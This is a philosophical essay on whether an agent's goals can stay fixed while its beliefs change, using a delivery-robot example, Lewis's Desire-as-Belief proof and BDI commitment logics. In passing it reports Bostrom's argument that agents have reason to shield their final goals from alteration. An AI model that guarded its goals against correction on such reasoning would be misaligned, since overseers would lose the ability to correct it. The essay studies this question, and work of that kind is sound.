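# Can an AI agent's goal resist revision by new beliefs?

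## Goals, beliefs and four senses of stability

In philosophy and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that acts in pursuit of a goal. People, many other animals, and some machines and programs are agents. Nearly all of them start with incomplete and partly wrong beliefs about their surroundings, which they correct as they learn. Whether an agent's goal can stay the same while its beliefs change is an old question about the human mind. It is also a practical question for anyone who builds an artificial agent, gives it a task, and wants to know what goal it will pursue once it has learned much more than its builders told it.

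Philosophers use "belief" to mean the attitude of taking something to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives everyday examples, such as that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. Most philosophers of mind think that a belief involves a representation, an internal state that stands for something. On the usual view, the state must also be available for drawing conclusions and choosing means to ends. An agent's beliefs together make up its world model, the part of the agent that represents how things are and what its actions would lead to. Belief updating is any change to the world model in response to evidence, testimony, reasoning or training.

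Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, separates an agent's "world-model" from its "belief". The world-model holds the general rules (what the agent would observe in each state of the world, and what each action would do), and the belief is the agent's running estimate of the current state. In his formalism only the belief changes, a simplification he admits is somewhat unrealistic. A learning agent may revise its world-model too.

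Goals are a different sort of representation. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, distinguishes indicative content, which informs whatever uses it, from imperative content, which gets its user to make something happen. A goal representation has imperative content: it represents what the agent aims at and, together with the agent's beliefs, helps select its actions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held family of theories says that to want something is to be disposed to act to get it, usually by doing whatever one believes will probably work. Someone who wants a mango goes to the fridge if she thinks there is one there, and otherwise to the shop. So a change of belief should change what an agent does, and continuing to open the empty fridge would hardly show that an agent holds its goal more firmly.

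### A delivery robot

Take a robot with one parcel and two roads. It puts a value of 10 on the parcel's arriving and 0 on its not arriving. The bridge road is short, and the robot gives it a 0.9 chance of success. The ring road is long and gets 0.7. Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, has a standard rule for such cases, which is to take the action with the highest expected value. Collins (1996), in *Supposition and Choice*, defines the expected value of an action A in this way:

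V(A) = Σ P_A(w) × v(w)

The sum runs over every outcome w that A might lead to. Here v(w) is the value the agent puts on w, and P_A(w) is the probability of w once the agent supposes that it does A. Evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about how the agent should suppose this, but the disagreement doesn't affect a robot choosing a road. The sum is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 for the bridge road and 7 for the ring road, so the robot sets off for the bridge.

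Then the robot receives a radio report that the bridge is out. It allows a small chance that the report is wrong, and it rates the ring road slightly lower because of the diverted traffic.

| | Chance of delivery, before | Expected value, before | Chance of delivery, after | Expected value, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge road | 0.9 | 9 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Ring road | 0.7 | 7 | 0.6 | 6 |

The robot turns round. Its choice has changed, and so has every probability in the table, but a delivered parcel is still worth 10.

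Expected value depends on the probabilities and the underlying values, v, so it can change in two ways. Collins calls a change that comes from the probabilities "doxastic" (from the Greek for belief) and a change that comes from v "valuational", terms he takes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, the agent's ranking of complete possible worlds never changes in Jeffrey's own model of doxastic change.

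A valuational change can produce the same behaviour as a change in belief. Suppose the bridge is fine, but the neighbours complain about the noise and an engineer gives the robot a penalty of 4 for each crossing. The bridge road is now worth 9 − 4 = 5 against 7 for the ring road, so the robot takes the ring road, just as it did after the radio report. As Levine notes, the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a world model with a goal. Suppose an experimenter varies the robot's confidence q that the bridge is open, and the robot switches to the bridge road when q passes 0.78. If there is no penalty for crossing, the bridge road is worth 9q, or about 7 at the switch, so the robot must value the ring road at about 7. If the penalty is 1, the bridge road is worth 9q − 1, or about 6, so the robot must value the ring road at about 6. Both pairings predict the switch equally well.

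News can also change v without acting as evidence. If the message about the bridge carries a software patch that overwrites the 10 with a 2, the robot undergoes both a valuational and a doxastic change. Whether a change is valuational or doxastic depends on which factor changed, regardless of the cause.

For a while, the robot also had the goal of crossing the bridge. This was an instrumental goal, which an agent has only as a means to something else. Its final goal, which it wanted for its own sake, was delivery. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that an agent normally has reason to protect its final goals from alteration, since it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. The argument covers only final goals, but he expects any intelligent agent to change its subgoals routinely as it learns. A final goal can also be temporary. *Bringing AI to Autonomous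 Systems* (2026) contrasts a self-driving car's destination, a transient goal that lapses on arrival, with its safety constraints, which hold throughout the drive. A goal that lapses because the agent has achieved it has not been revised by a new belief in any interesting sense.

All this assumes that an agent has a P and a v that can be told apart. Even theories that express both goals and beliefs as probabilities tend to keep them separate. In active inference, an account of agency from neuroscience that Levine presents alongside the expected value formula, a goal is a probability distribution over observations, and the agent acts to make its observations probable under that distribution. Levine's example is an animal whose goal distribution is concentrated at its normal body temperature. Being chilled is improbable under that distribution, so the animal acts to get warm. If the animal's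 own forecast replaced the goal distribution, the animal would avoid surprise by going somewhere dark and silent, where nothing unexpected happens.

Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, dispute the split between goals and beliefs. They argue that an agent sorts its experiences into states according to its goal. For someone who only wants to reach the park, all routes there count as one. If they also want coffee on the way, the routes divide into those that pass the café and those that don't. If that is right, a change of goal changes the agent's world model. It is less clear what the account implies about how learning affects goals, because it holds the agent's model of its environment fixed. The delivery robot has a clear boundary between goals and beliefs because its designers drew one. A system that learned both together might have only a blurred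 boundary, or none.

### Four things that may stay the same

"The robot's goal has not changed" can mean at least four things: that the goal's vehicle, its content, its role or the robot's outward behaviour has stayed the same. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that does the representing, and the content is what that state represents. The robot's vehicle might be a few bytes in a file, with the content that the parcel reaches 12 Mill Lane. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's forum post, explains that the candidates for the vehicle in an artificial neural network include the activity of single units and directions in activation space (the space of all the network's possible patterns of activity). A goal's role is how it affects the choice of actions. Outward behaviour is all that the person at the roadside sees.

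If the robot's file is copied to a second disk and the first is erased, the content survives a complete change of vehicle. Brains may slowly do something similar. In mice that repeated a virtual navigation task for many days, individual neurons in the posterior parietal cortex kept changing their relation to the animals' behaviour, according to *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*. The mice already ran the maze almost perfectly, yet a decoder (a program that reads the animal's position off the neural activity) did worse the more days separated its training and testing. One proposed explanation is that many cells share the code redundantly, so single cells can change while the pattern across the population still carries the information.

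Some of the drift may come from changes in the input. In *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026) tracked the eyes of fourteen adults who looked at the same pictures over several weeks, and found that their gaze shifted steadily. When the researchers masked the pictures to match these shifts and fed them to an artificial network with fixed weights, the network's activity drifted too. The mouse finding also concerns the animal's location, which is a belief-like content, so it supports the general point about vehicles better than it supports any claim about goals.

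The reverse case, a constant vehicle with shifting content, may occur in language models. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction inside Google's Gemma 3 model that separates true answers from false ones. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples of reversed answers, the false answers moved to the side where the true ones had been. They also fitted a direction to withstand this trick. It kept separating true answers from false ones for basic science questions, but after a long conversation about machine consciousness it reversed for questions about whether the model has experiences.

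The direction may have come to mean something else, or it may have kept its meaning while the model's judgments changed, much as a column of mercury stands for temperature whether it is high or low. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that their simpler direction had tracked the answer the model treated as correct to give. If so, its content never changed and the original label was wrong. They also found that pushing the model's activity along a single direction had very different effects at different points in a conversation. The direction's role therefore changed while the vehicle stayed the same, whichever reading of its content is right.

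A goal can also lose its role while keeping its content. If the line about Mill Lane stays in the robot's memory but the planner reads its values from another file, the robot still stores a description of a delivered parcel, but that description no longer affects what it does. Bostrom allows for this when he remarks that an agent may not count as having a motivation unless the motivation is functionally integrated with its decision-making. Conversely, if someone types a different address into the slot the planner consults, the role persists but the content changes.

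Behaviour is the easiest to separate from the rest. The bridge report changed behaviour without changing the goal. A desire may also produce no behaviour at all, as with the woman in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy who craves a mango but can't face the trip to the shop. Levine describes a pizza drone that has the right goal but sets the pizza down in traffic because its map labels a highway as the delivery address. Behaviour can also stay the same while the goal changes. If the engineer swaps "parcel delivered" for "battery full" in a town where the only charger stands at the customer's door, the robot will drive the same route as before, and nobody will notice the change unless the charger is moved.

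A goal must keep its content and role to resist revision by new beliefs. Its vehicle may change freely, and the agent's behaviour should adapt to the new beliefs. A goal is insulated if the agent can combine it with beliefs in planning but those beliefs cannot alter it. Insulation makes an agent more predictable and harder to talk out of its task, whether the goal is good or bad.

### Five kinds of threatening belief

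New beliefs can bear on a goal in quite different ways, and an agent might withstand some of them and give way to others.

1. The means will not work. This is the bridge report, or the case of someone who prefers fluoride toothpaste, stops believing that fluoride prevents cavities, and drops the preference. The instrumental goal goes and the final goal stays.

2. The goal is already achieved, or it is impossible. If the parcel has arrived, every action has an expected value of 10, and if it has burned, every action has an expected value of 0. Either way the goal no longer favours one action over another, though v is what it always was. Certainty is rare, however. A robot that is 99 per cent sure of having delivered the parcel has an expected value of 9.9, and if a free trip back to check (and put right any failure) would raise that to 99.9 per cent, the trip is worth 0.09. Bostrom imagines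 an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips and, having made them, goes on testing whether it really has.

3. The terms of the goal refer to nothing. There is no Mill Lane and never was. Representations can be about things that do not exist, as Martínez points out with the example of beliefs about tree spirits, so the goal may keep a content of some kind. But the robot can no longer say which outcomes would count as success, and in the extreme case, an ontological crisis, the agent's new way of describing the world leaves its goal without a definition.

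4. The goal is not worth pursuing. The robot learns that the parcel is junk mail which the customer will throw away unopened. If v already distinguishes useful parcels from useless ones, this is ordinary doxastic change. If v assigns 10 to any delivered parcel whatever, the news has nothing to work on, and the robot drives on with full knowledge of what it is carrying.

5. Someone installed the goal by mistake. The engineer meant to type 21 Mill Lane. Martínez observes that an imperative representation can be faulty without misrepresenting anything, by being a command that one should not obey, and this is such a case. Nothing in the formula records where v came from. A robot whose final goal is delivery to number 12 can know all about the slip and still go to number 12. A robot whose final goal is to do what the engineer intended learns from the same news only that it had the wrong address,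 and it goes to number 21.

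## Whether a belief can count against a goal

The robot that drives on with a parcel it knows to be junk is not mistaken about the world, but philosophers disagree about whether it is making some other kind of mistake. Much of the argument starts from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, who thought that a desire has no "representative quality" that would make it a copy of something else. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, take him to be contrasting desires with beliefs, which do copy the world when they are true. If Hume was right, evidence cannot refute a final goal as it can a belief, because a final goal does not represent the world.

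### The Humean argument

Spelled out, the argument has five steps.

1. Only a desire moves an agent to act, with the help of beliefs about how to satisfy it.
2. A belief is supposed to fit the world. Where the two disagree, the belief is at fault.
3. A desire is not supposed to fit the world as it is. Where the two disagree, the agent has a reason to change the world.
4. So evidence that something is not the case counts against believing it, and does not count against wanting it.
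5. So no belief can by itself rationally require an agent to adopt a final goal or to give one up.

David Lewis defends step 1 with an example in *Desire as belief* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1988). A philosophy department has to choose between two candidates. Neiss is an affable old friend of yours, while Meane is unpleasant but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane, against every inclination, because you believe that hiring Meane would be good. Lewis answers that the belief did not move you without a desire, because you also wanted to hire the best candidate, though this desire was a cold one, with no enthusiasm in it. This answer protects step 1 but makes it rather uninformative, since "desire" now covers anything that moves an agent, though that is probably the right sense of the word for a robot.

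Steps 2 and 3 rely on what philosophers call direction of fit. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated it with a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the purchases don't match the list, the shopper has made a mistake, whereas if they don't match the detective's record, the record is wrong. Michael Smith, a defender of Hume, tried to turn this distinction into a claim about causes. Roughly, someone's belief that a door is shut tends to disappear when they perceive the door as open, whereas a desire for the door to be shut tends to survive that perception and lead them to get it closed.

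Sobel and Copp object to Smith's claim on either reading of "perception". If having the perception includes believing that the door is open, Smith has explained belief in terms of belief. If the perception is only an appearance, his claim is false, because a driver on a hot road can see what looks like a puddle ahead and have no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. Requiring the perception to count as evidence doesn't help, because the driver would have to take it as evidence, which is again a belief.

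They also describe desires that vanish when they ought to persist. Sue supports the 49ers, an American football team, as long as the team does well. She really does want them to win, but she stops wanting it when she sees them losing.

A Humean can reply by giving up the attempt to define belief and desire from scratch. If we already know what a belief is, we can still say that believing the door is open conflicts with believing it is shut, but not with wanting it shut. A Humean can also reply that beliefs and desires differ in how they ought to respond to evidence, regardless of how they actually respond. Sobel and Copp object that such norms must rest on some prior difference between the two states, just as murder is wrong because of facts about the killing. They suggest that beliefs and desires differ in many roles at once, including the inferences they support, and that direction of fit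 captures only part of this.

The Humean can accept that suggestion and keep the argument, because steps 2 to 4 require only that evidence bears on beliefs in a way that it does not bear on desires. Sobel and Copp agree that beliefs and desires are subject to different norms. Sue's case is more damaging to the idea that desires are durable by nature.

### Desire as belief about the good

Step 5 does not obviously follow from step 4. That the parcel has not arrived is no reason to stop wanting it to arrive. But an agent might also come to believe that its arrival would not be good, and this belief is about the merits of the very thing the agent wants. Anti-Humeans hold that such a belief does make a rational demand on desire. Lewis gave their view an exact form, the Desire-as-Belief thesis, so that he could refute it. A rational agent, on this thesis, desires a thing exactly to the degree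 that it believes the thing to be good:

V(A) = P(A is good)

Here V(A) is the expected value of A, as before, but on a scale from 0 to 1. If the thesis is true, evidence can count against a final goal. If an agent is sure its goal is good, and then an argument lowers its confidence to 0.3, it must want the goal less by the same amount.

Lewis's simplest proof against the thesis comes from a second paper, published in 1996. Williams (2010) sets it out line by line in *Counterfactual desire as belief*. The proof uses the evidential version of the expected value formula, which weights each outcome w by P(w | A), the probability of w given that A is true.

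1. Before the agent learns anything, the thesis gives V(A) = P(A is good).

2. Now the agent learns that A is true. By the standard rule for updating, called conditionalization, its new probability for each outcome is the old P(w | A). To work out the new V(A), it must take the probability of each outcome given A, but it has already taken A into account, and doing so twice changes nothing. The weights are the same as before. The values of the outcomes, v(w), have not changed either, so V(A) is unchanged. Philosophers call this premise Invariance.

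3. The thesis is about all rational agents, so it must still hold after the update. The agent's new probability that A is good is its old P(A is good | A), and this must equal V(A), which has not moved. Putting the equations together gives P(A is good | A) = P(A is good). In other words, A and "A is good" are probabilistically independent: the truth of one is no evidence about the other.

4. Ordinary learning destroys this independence.

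The result at step 3 is already strange. In *Doing What Is Best*, Piller (2000) states it as the claim that nothing can be evidence for its own goodness, and gives a simple counterexample. John goes to a party only when he feels cheerful, and a party always goes well when John is cheerful. His arrival is therefore evidence that his arrival is a good thing.

Step 4 removes any hope an anti-Humean might still have that at least some agents' beliefs have the required independence. Let A be the proposition that the parcel is delivered. The robot assigns a probability of 0.5 to both A and "A is good", and the two are independent. The thesis sets the value of A at 0.5. A dispatcher then tells the robot that one combination is impossible, that the parcel isn't delivered and its delivery would not have been good. The robot has learned only that at least one of A and "A is good" is true.

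| | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered, and delivery is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Delivered, and delivery is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Not delivered, though delivery would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Not delivered, and delivery would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

"Delivery is good" is true in the first and third rows, so its probability has risen from 1/2 to 2/3. By the thesis, the value of delivery should now be 2/3. But expected value depends only on the two rows in which the parcel arrives, and those are still equally likely, so the value of delivery is still 1/2. The robot can satisfy the thesis or the expected value formula, but not both.

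Hájek and Pettit (2004) point out in *Desire Beyond Belief* that requiring only a rough match between desire and belief does not help the thesis much, because the gap can be very large. If both probabilities start at 0.01, the same message raises the probability that delivery is good to just over 0.5, but the value of delivery stays at 0.01. The only agents that avoid this problem are those already certain of so much that the message makes no difference.

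### Replies to the proof

Piller suspects that the argument is flawed because it would prove too much. Humeans also think a rational agent should do what it believes is best by the light of its own desires. If no belief can ever require a desire, then a robot that has correctly worked out that the ring road has the highest expected value is under no rational pressure to want to take it, a conclusion that hardly any theory of rational choice could accept.

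Several critics locate the error in Invariance. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, observe that Lewis took his decision theory from Richard Jeffrey, and that in Jeffrey's theory value measures how welcome a piece of news would be. A statement that is true whatever happens is never news, and by convention its value is zero. For any A, the values of A and of not-A, each weighted by its probability, must average out to that zero. As the agent becomes sure of A, the weight on not-A disappears, so the value of A must itself go to zero. If you are almost certain that you will survive the day, hearing that you will is no great thrill. Learning A therefore does change V(A), and step 2 fails. (Jeffrey himself had accepted a thesis that implies Invariance, according to Stefánsson (2014), in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*.)

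This point about Jeffrey's scale is sound, but it has less bearing on goals than it may seem to. As Bradley and Stefánsson stress, only the scale's zero point has moved, and the agent can rank possible worlds as it did before.

Dropping Invariance does not save the simple form of the thesis either. Bradley and Stefánsson imagine that you are sailing with two friends, Ann and Bob, who both fall overboard. You are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, and you find saving both about twice as desirable as saving her alone. The thesis then requires your probability that saving both is good to be about twice a number close to 1, but no probability can exceed 1. The problem arises because the simple thesis allows only two grades, good and not good, so it has to represent degrees of goodness as degrees of confidence.

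Separating the two leads to a better thesis. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposes that a rational agent desires a thing to the degree of its expected goodness:

V(A) = Σ g × P(the world is good to degree g | A)

The dispatcher's message causes no problem here because the probabilities are conditional on A. If a good delivery makes the world good to degree 1, and one that is not good makes it good to degree 0, then the expected goodness of delivery is 1/2 both before and after the message. However, Nissan-Rozen (2015) shows in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis* that this formula too can hold only in trivial cases if one adds three other conditions that he thinks reasonable.

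Broome thinks Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept his formula. They disagree about what makes a world good to degree g. Humeans think it is ultimately what people desire, and anti-Humeans think it is something else. So an agent can satisfy the formula whether or not its final goal is responsive to evidence about value.

Hájek and Pettit keep the original equation but let the meaning of "good" vary. The proof treats "A is good" as one fixed proposition, true in the same possible situations before and after the agent learns something. On some theories of ethics, this is false. On the view G. E. Moore called subjectivism, calling a thing good expresses the belief that you approve of it, so "good" is indexical, like "I" or "here", and what it refers to depends on the speaker's state. When the robot's probabilities shift, the proposition that "delivery is good" expresses may shift too,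 and its probability may stay at 1/2. Piller reaches a similar conclusion by analogy. Someone who is certain that their confidence in rain is one half sees dark clouds and becomes certain that it is nine tenths. They have not broken any rule of updating, because the confidence they were certain about has itself changed.

Lewis anticipated this escape and called it too easy. One difficulty is that two people arguing over whether something is good would each be reporting their own attitude, and so would not contradict each other. Hájek and Pettit reply that people who assume they have similar minds can treat a difference in attitude as a sign that one of them has gone wrong. Even if that reply works, the indexical reading does little to help the anti-Humean show that a belief can count against a final goal. If "my goal is worthless" means "I do not approve of my goal", an agent that comes to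 believe it on good grounds has already stopped approving of the goal, so the belief records the loss of the goal and cannot be the reason for it. Hájek and Pettit come close to saying this when they suggest that Hume was concerned with beliefs about the world apart from our desires, and that their proposal may be compatible with the spirit of his view.

Other critics object to how the proof is set up. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, counts Ruth Weintraub among those who think Lewis chose an implausible version of anti-Humeanism, and Williams credits her with noticing that a different decision theory might avoid the result. Campbell's own objection is more direct. Let H be the proposition that a good state of affairs obtains. It is trivially true that H would be good and trivially false that not-H would be, so by the thesis the value of H is 1 and the value of not-H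 is 0. Campbell derives from this that P(A is good) must always equal P(H | A). This probability is already conditional on A, so learning A cannot change it. The independence at step 3 then holds automatically, and Lewis was not entitled to treat "A is good" as a separate proposition that overlaps with A.

The derivation seems to move the difficulty elsewhere. Suppose some fixed proposition does have a probability that always equals P(H | A). If the agent then learns that either A or this proposition is true, a message like the dispatcher's, the proposition's probability goes up. P(H | A) stays the same, because the message excludes no case in which A is true, so the two are no longer equal. Campbell acknowledges that an earlier theorem of Lewis's, about conditional probabilities in general, would rule out such a proposition. He replies that the theorem is controversial and that this would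 be a different argument anyway. That is true, but an anti-Humean who wants to keep the thesis needs an answer to both arguments.

Another possibility is that a rational agent can't simply learn the dispatcher's message, because it mixes a fact with a value. In *Desire-as-belief revisited*, Bradley and List (2009) construct agents that keep the two apart. Each possible world in their model pairs a complete set of facts with a complete set of truths about value, and the agent's probabilities for the two are independent. As long as the agent learns only facts, its beliefs about value don't change, and an equation between desire and belief about the good still holds after every update. Williams likewise doubts that an agent could coherently update on any given proposition.

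Keeping this model consistent has a drawback, which is that no fact can count as evidence for or against the agent's genuine beliefs about what is good. If the agent learns that the parcel is junk mail, it can want the delivery less, since it may always have thought junk mail wasn't worth delivering. But no fact can show it that it was wrong about junk mail. Its final values are therefore as well protected from factual evidence as they would be on a Humean view.

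In *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, Byrne and Hájek (1997) suggest that the anti-Humean adopt causal decision theory. This theory weights outcomes by what the act would bring about, so it does not tie V(A) to probabilities conditional on A. Williams shows that the contradiction returns under some common formulations of causal decision theory, and argues that the formulation that avoids it has other problems. The case of Ann and Bob in the water arises on either theory.

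Lewis has probably refuted the claim that the strength of a desire exactly equals the degree of belief in a fixed proposition about goodness, at least for agents that can learn freely about facts and values together. But beliefs about value may still place demands on desire. For example, the demand that desire match expected goodness, in the anti-Humean's sense of "goodness", is consistent with his proof.

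### An agent that thinks its final goal worthless

Suppose the robot becomes certain that delivering the parcel is worthless, and this belief is not about its own desires. The value of delivery must then fall to 0 under the simple anti-Humean equation. An anti-Humean who prefers Broome's formula will reach much the same conclusion, provided that delivery adds nothing to the goodness of the world. If the robot still wants delivery for its own sake, it is irrational.

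A Humean who accepts step 5 sees nothing irrational in the robot driving on. Another final goal could keep it at home, such as a cold desire to avoid worthless errands that put a value of −12 on making one. Since the delivery is worth 10, the trip would then be worth −2. The Humean gives the same kind of explanation when someone abandons a project after deciding it is pointless. This makes the vote for Meane an awkward test, because an observer sees the same behaviour whether a belief about the good has overruled a desire or only informed another one.

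Not all Humeans accept step 5. Smith's theory is about what motivation consists of. He allows that rationality may require an agent with certain beliefs to have certain desires, as long as the agent could in fact have one without the other. Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that a Humean of this kind could even endorse the Desire-as-Belief thesis. Such a Humean would agree that the robot ought to give up its goal, and would insist only that it might fail to do so.

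Both sides are therefore arguing about what a rational agent must do, not predicting what an actual agent will do. Bradley and Stefánsson remark that if the Desire-as-Belief thesis were a claim about psychology, no proof would be needed to refute it, since everyone knows people whose desires don't match their judgments. Humean independence doesn't predict behavior either. It implies that the robot would make no mistake by keeping its goal, but leaves open whether the process that installs the new belief will also change the 10. Sue stopped wanting the 49ers to win when she saw the score, even though she had no reason to stop. The argument also assumes that the goal is not itself a belief. If designers encode an agent's goal as a prior belief, or if the agent has to reason about what its goal is, evidence can bear on the goal whichever side is right about Hume.

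## Formal rules that shield a goal from new beliefs

If the Humean argument is right, no belief can refute a final goal, but an agent can still lose the goal in other ways. A designer who wants a robot's goal to last can store it separately from the robot's beliefs and write a rule specifying which beliefs may end it. The designer can also write the goal as a belief and forbid revising it in response to evidence. Logicians and computer scientists have developed versions of both approaches.

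### Commitment rules

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in the 1980s that an intention is more than a combination of belief and desire. It is a partial plan that the agent has committed itself to carrying out. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, turned much of this idea into logic by stating the conditions under which an agent can drop a goal. Their central notion is the persistent goal. As Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007) explain in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, an agent has a persistent goal that φ (any statement, such as "the parcel is at 12 Mill Lane") if it meets three conditions:

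1. It has chosen that φ will be true later.
2. It believes that φ is not true now.
3. It will not give up the choice before it believes either that φ is true or that φ will never be true.

Under the third condition, a robot with a persistent goal of delivering its parcel keeps that goal even if it learns that the parcel is junk mail or that the engineer mistyped the address. Cohen and Levesque also describe a weaker, relativized commitment, which lets the agent drop the goal if it acquires a further belief that the designer has specified, such as that the engineer has cancelled the order.

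Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treat beliefs, desires and intentions as three separate kinds of state (hence "BDI"). They define a goal as a chosen desire that is consistent with the agent's other goals and that the agent believes it can achieve. An intention is a goal that the agent has committed to pursuing. They distinguish three degrees of commitment. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has achieved it. A single-minded agent also drops the intention if it no longer believes success is possible. An open-minded agent keeps the intention until it believes it has achieved it or until it no longer has the goal.

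Suppose the delivery robot intends that the parcel reach number 12.

| What the robot learns | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge is out | Keeps the intention, takes the ring road | Keeps it, takes the ring road | Keeps it, takes the ring road |
| The parcel has arrived | May drop it | May drop it | May drop it |
| The parcel has burned | Keeps it | May drop it | May drop it |
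| The parcel is junk mail | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it unless delivery is no longer a goal |
| The engineer meant number 21 | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it unless delivery to number 12 is no longer a goal |

The open-minded entries are vague because Rao and Georgeff don't say what makes an agent change its goals. Under the rule, that depends on whatever process chooses the goals.

The first row would be different if the robot were committed to a means. A robot blindly committed to crossing the bridge would wait at the broken bridge until it could cross. Rao and Georgeff therefore find mixing the rules interesting, and describe an agent that is open-minded about its ends but single-minded about its chosen means. A designer who wants a stable final goal would probably want the reverse, a robot that keeps its goal of making the delivery but readily changes its route.

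Cohen and Levesque's condition differs from single-minded commitment when the robot is unsure whether it can deliver the parcel. Suppose a storm may have closed both roads for good. Under Cohen and Levesque's condition, the robot must keep its persistent goal because it does not believe that the parcel will never arrive. Single-minded commitment lets it stop because it does not believe that delivery is still an option. Belief is all or nothing in both logics, so a designer whose robot works with probabilities has to decide how improbable success must be before it counts as impossible.

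After the fire, the robot may drop the intention and still value a delivered parcel at 10. Suppose the report was wrong and a different parcel burned. The definition of a persistent goal includes no way to restore a goal that the agent has dropped. A robot with a separate record of its values could choose the delivery again, while a robot without one would stay in the depot. A liar could also exploit this weakness by telling the robot that the parcel has arrived, even if calling the errand pointless would not make the robot abandon it.

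Blind commitment closes part of this gap, but it can leave an agent pursuing the impossible. In Rao and Georgeff's full system, it can instead lead the agent to a false belief. Their axioms imply that an agent believes that whatever it intends is possible. To rule out endless procrastination, they also require the agent to give up every intention eventually. They prove that a blindly committed agent will inevitably come to believe that it has delivered the parcel, because it can give up the delivery only by believing this. If the parcel has burned, a robot that obeys all the axioms must end up with a false belief. If its beliefs must also be true, no such robot is possible. An actual program that followed only the blind rule would presumably keep driving.

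Munindar Singh found a related fault in Cohen and Levesque's theory. As Creel and colleagues report, the theory implies that certain persistent goals come true whether or not the agent does anything. This follows whenever the agent has accurate beliefs about the goal and doesn't come to think it impossible before dropping it. Creel and colleagues repair this by assuming that a committed agent doesn't put off acting forever.

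If only certain beliefs can end a goal, the agent's choice of beliefs matters a good deal when the evidence leaves it a choice. In *The role of goals in belief selection*, Boella, da Costa Pereira and colleagues (2009) imagine a politician who believes that liberal economic policy and government spending each lower unemployment, and that lower unemployment will get him re-elected. Then someone he trusts convinces him that a liberal policy will not get him re-elected. He must now give up either the belief that liberal policy lowers unemployment or the belief that lower unemployment wins elections, and he has no evidence about which is wrong.

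If the politician gives up the belief that lower unemployment wins elections, he sees no way to win, and if he is single-minded, he may drop the goal. If he gives up the belief about liberal policy instead, he can still try spending. Boella and colleagues recommend giving up the belief about liberal policy. He can then still win if lower unemployment does win elections, and if it doesn't, he could not have won anyway. They distinguish this from wishful thinking, in which he would keep believing in liberal policy because he wanted it to work.

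The recommendation holds only if his beliefs don't affect whether they are true and he cares only about re-election. Otherwise he should count what he would lose by running a hopeless campaign. Still, it shows how a goal can influence the beliefs its survival depends on, even if the agent denies no evidence.

### Bold and cautious agents

How often an agent should reconsider depends partly on how fast its world changes. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested this in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), using a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid on which holes appear and disappear. An agent scored points by reaching holes before they disappeared. Bold agents finished each plan before making another. Cautious agents reconsidered after every step, and planning took time away from moving. The researchers varied how fast the world changed and measured each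 agent's score as a share of the points available.

The bold agents did better in slowly changing worlds, because the cautious ones spent time rechecking plans that were still good. The cautious agents tended to do better when the world changed quickly, because they noticed when a hole disappeared or a better one appeared. Bold agents also improved if they replanned when their target disappeared, which roughly corresponds to moving from blind to single-minded commitment.

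However, all these agents wanted points throughout. They differed in how long they stuck to a plan for reaching a particular hole, which is an instrumental goal. The experiments are good evidence that rechecking the map helps when bridges often fail, but they don't test whether the robot should ever reconsider wanting the parcel delivered. Boldness also has an advantage only when reconsidering takes time or other resources. Otherwise, an agent would lose nothing by reconsidering at every step.

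### The beliefs that support a goal

An agent might believe many things about its goal besides that it has been achieved or is impossible. Paglieri and Castelfranchi (2006), in *The Role of Beliefs in Goal Dynamics*, call the usual short list of relevant beliefs oversimplified and offer a longer one. In their model, a goal passes through four stages between desire and action, and different beliefs help or block it at each stage.

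| Stage | What the goal becomes | Beliefs that help | Beliefs that block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | Active (a desire) | That something associated with the goal is present, or that a condition built into the goal holds | |
| Evaluation | Pursuable | | That it is already achieved, will come about by itself, or is impossible |
| Deliberation | Chosen | That it is valuable or urgent | That it costs too much or conflicts with another goal |
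| Checking | Executive (ready for action) | That a certain action will achieve it | That the agent lacks the skill, or that conditions are wrong |

Paglieri and Castelfranchi hold that an agent cannot activate, maintain or pursue a goal without beliefs that support it, so every item of news about the parcel can affect the robot's goal. The fire blocks the goal at evaluation. Learning that the parcel is junk mail lowers the robot's estimate of the goal's value, so the robot may no longer choose delivery, though it may still desire it. The engineer's mistake could affect an earlier stage, activation. If the robot wanted to deliver to number 12 only if this was the right address, the correction removes the belief that activated the goal, and the robot loses the desire too.

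They also argue, against Bratman, that an intention is a "molecule" built from goals and beliefs. On this view, an agent that intends to deliver the parcel has chosen to deliver it, has chosen an action such as driving to Mill Lane, and believes that the action will get the parcel delivered. No designer could shield such an intention from beliefs, because a belief is one of its parts.

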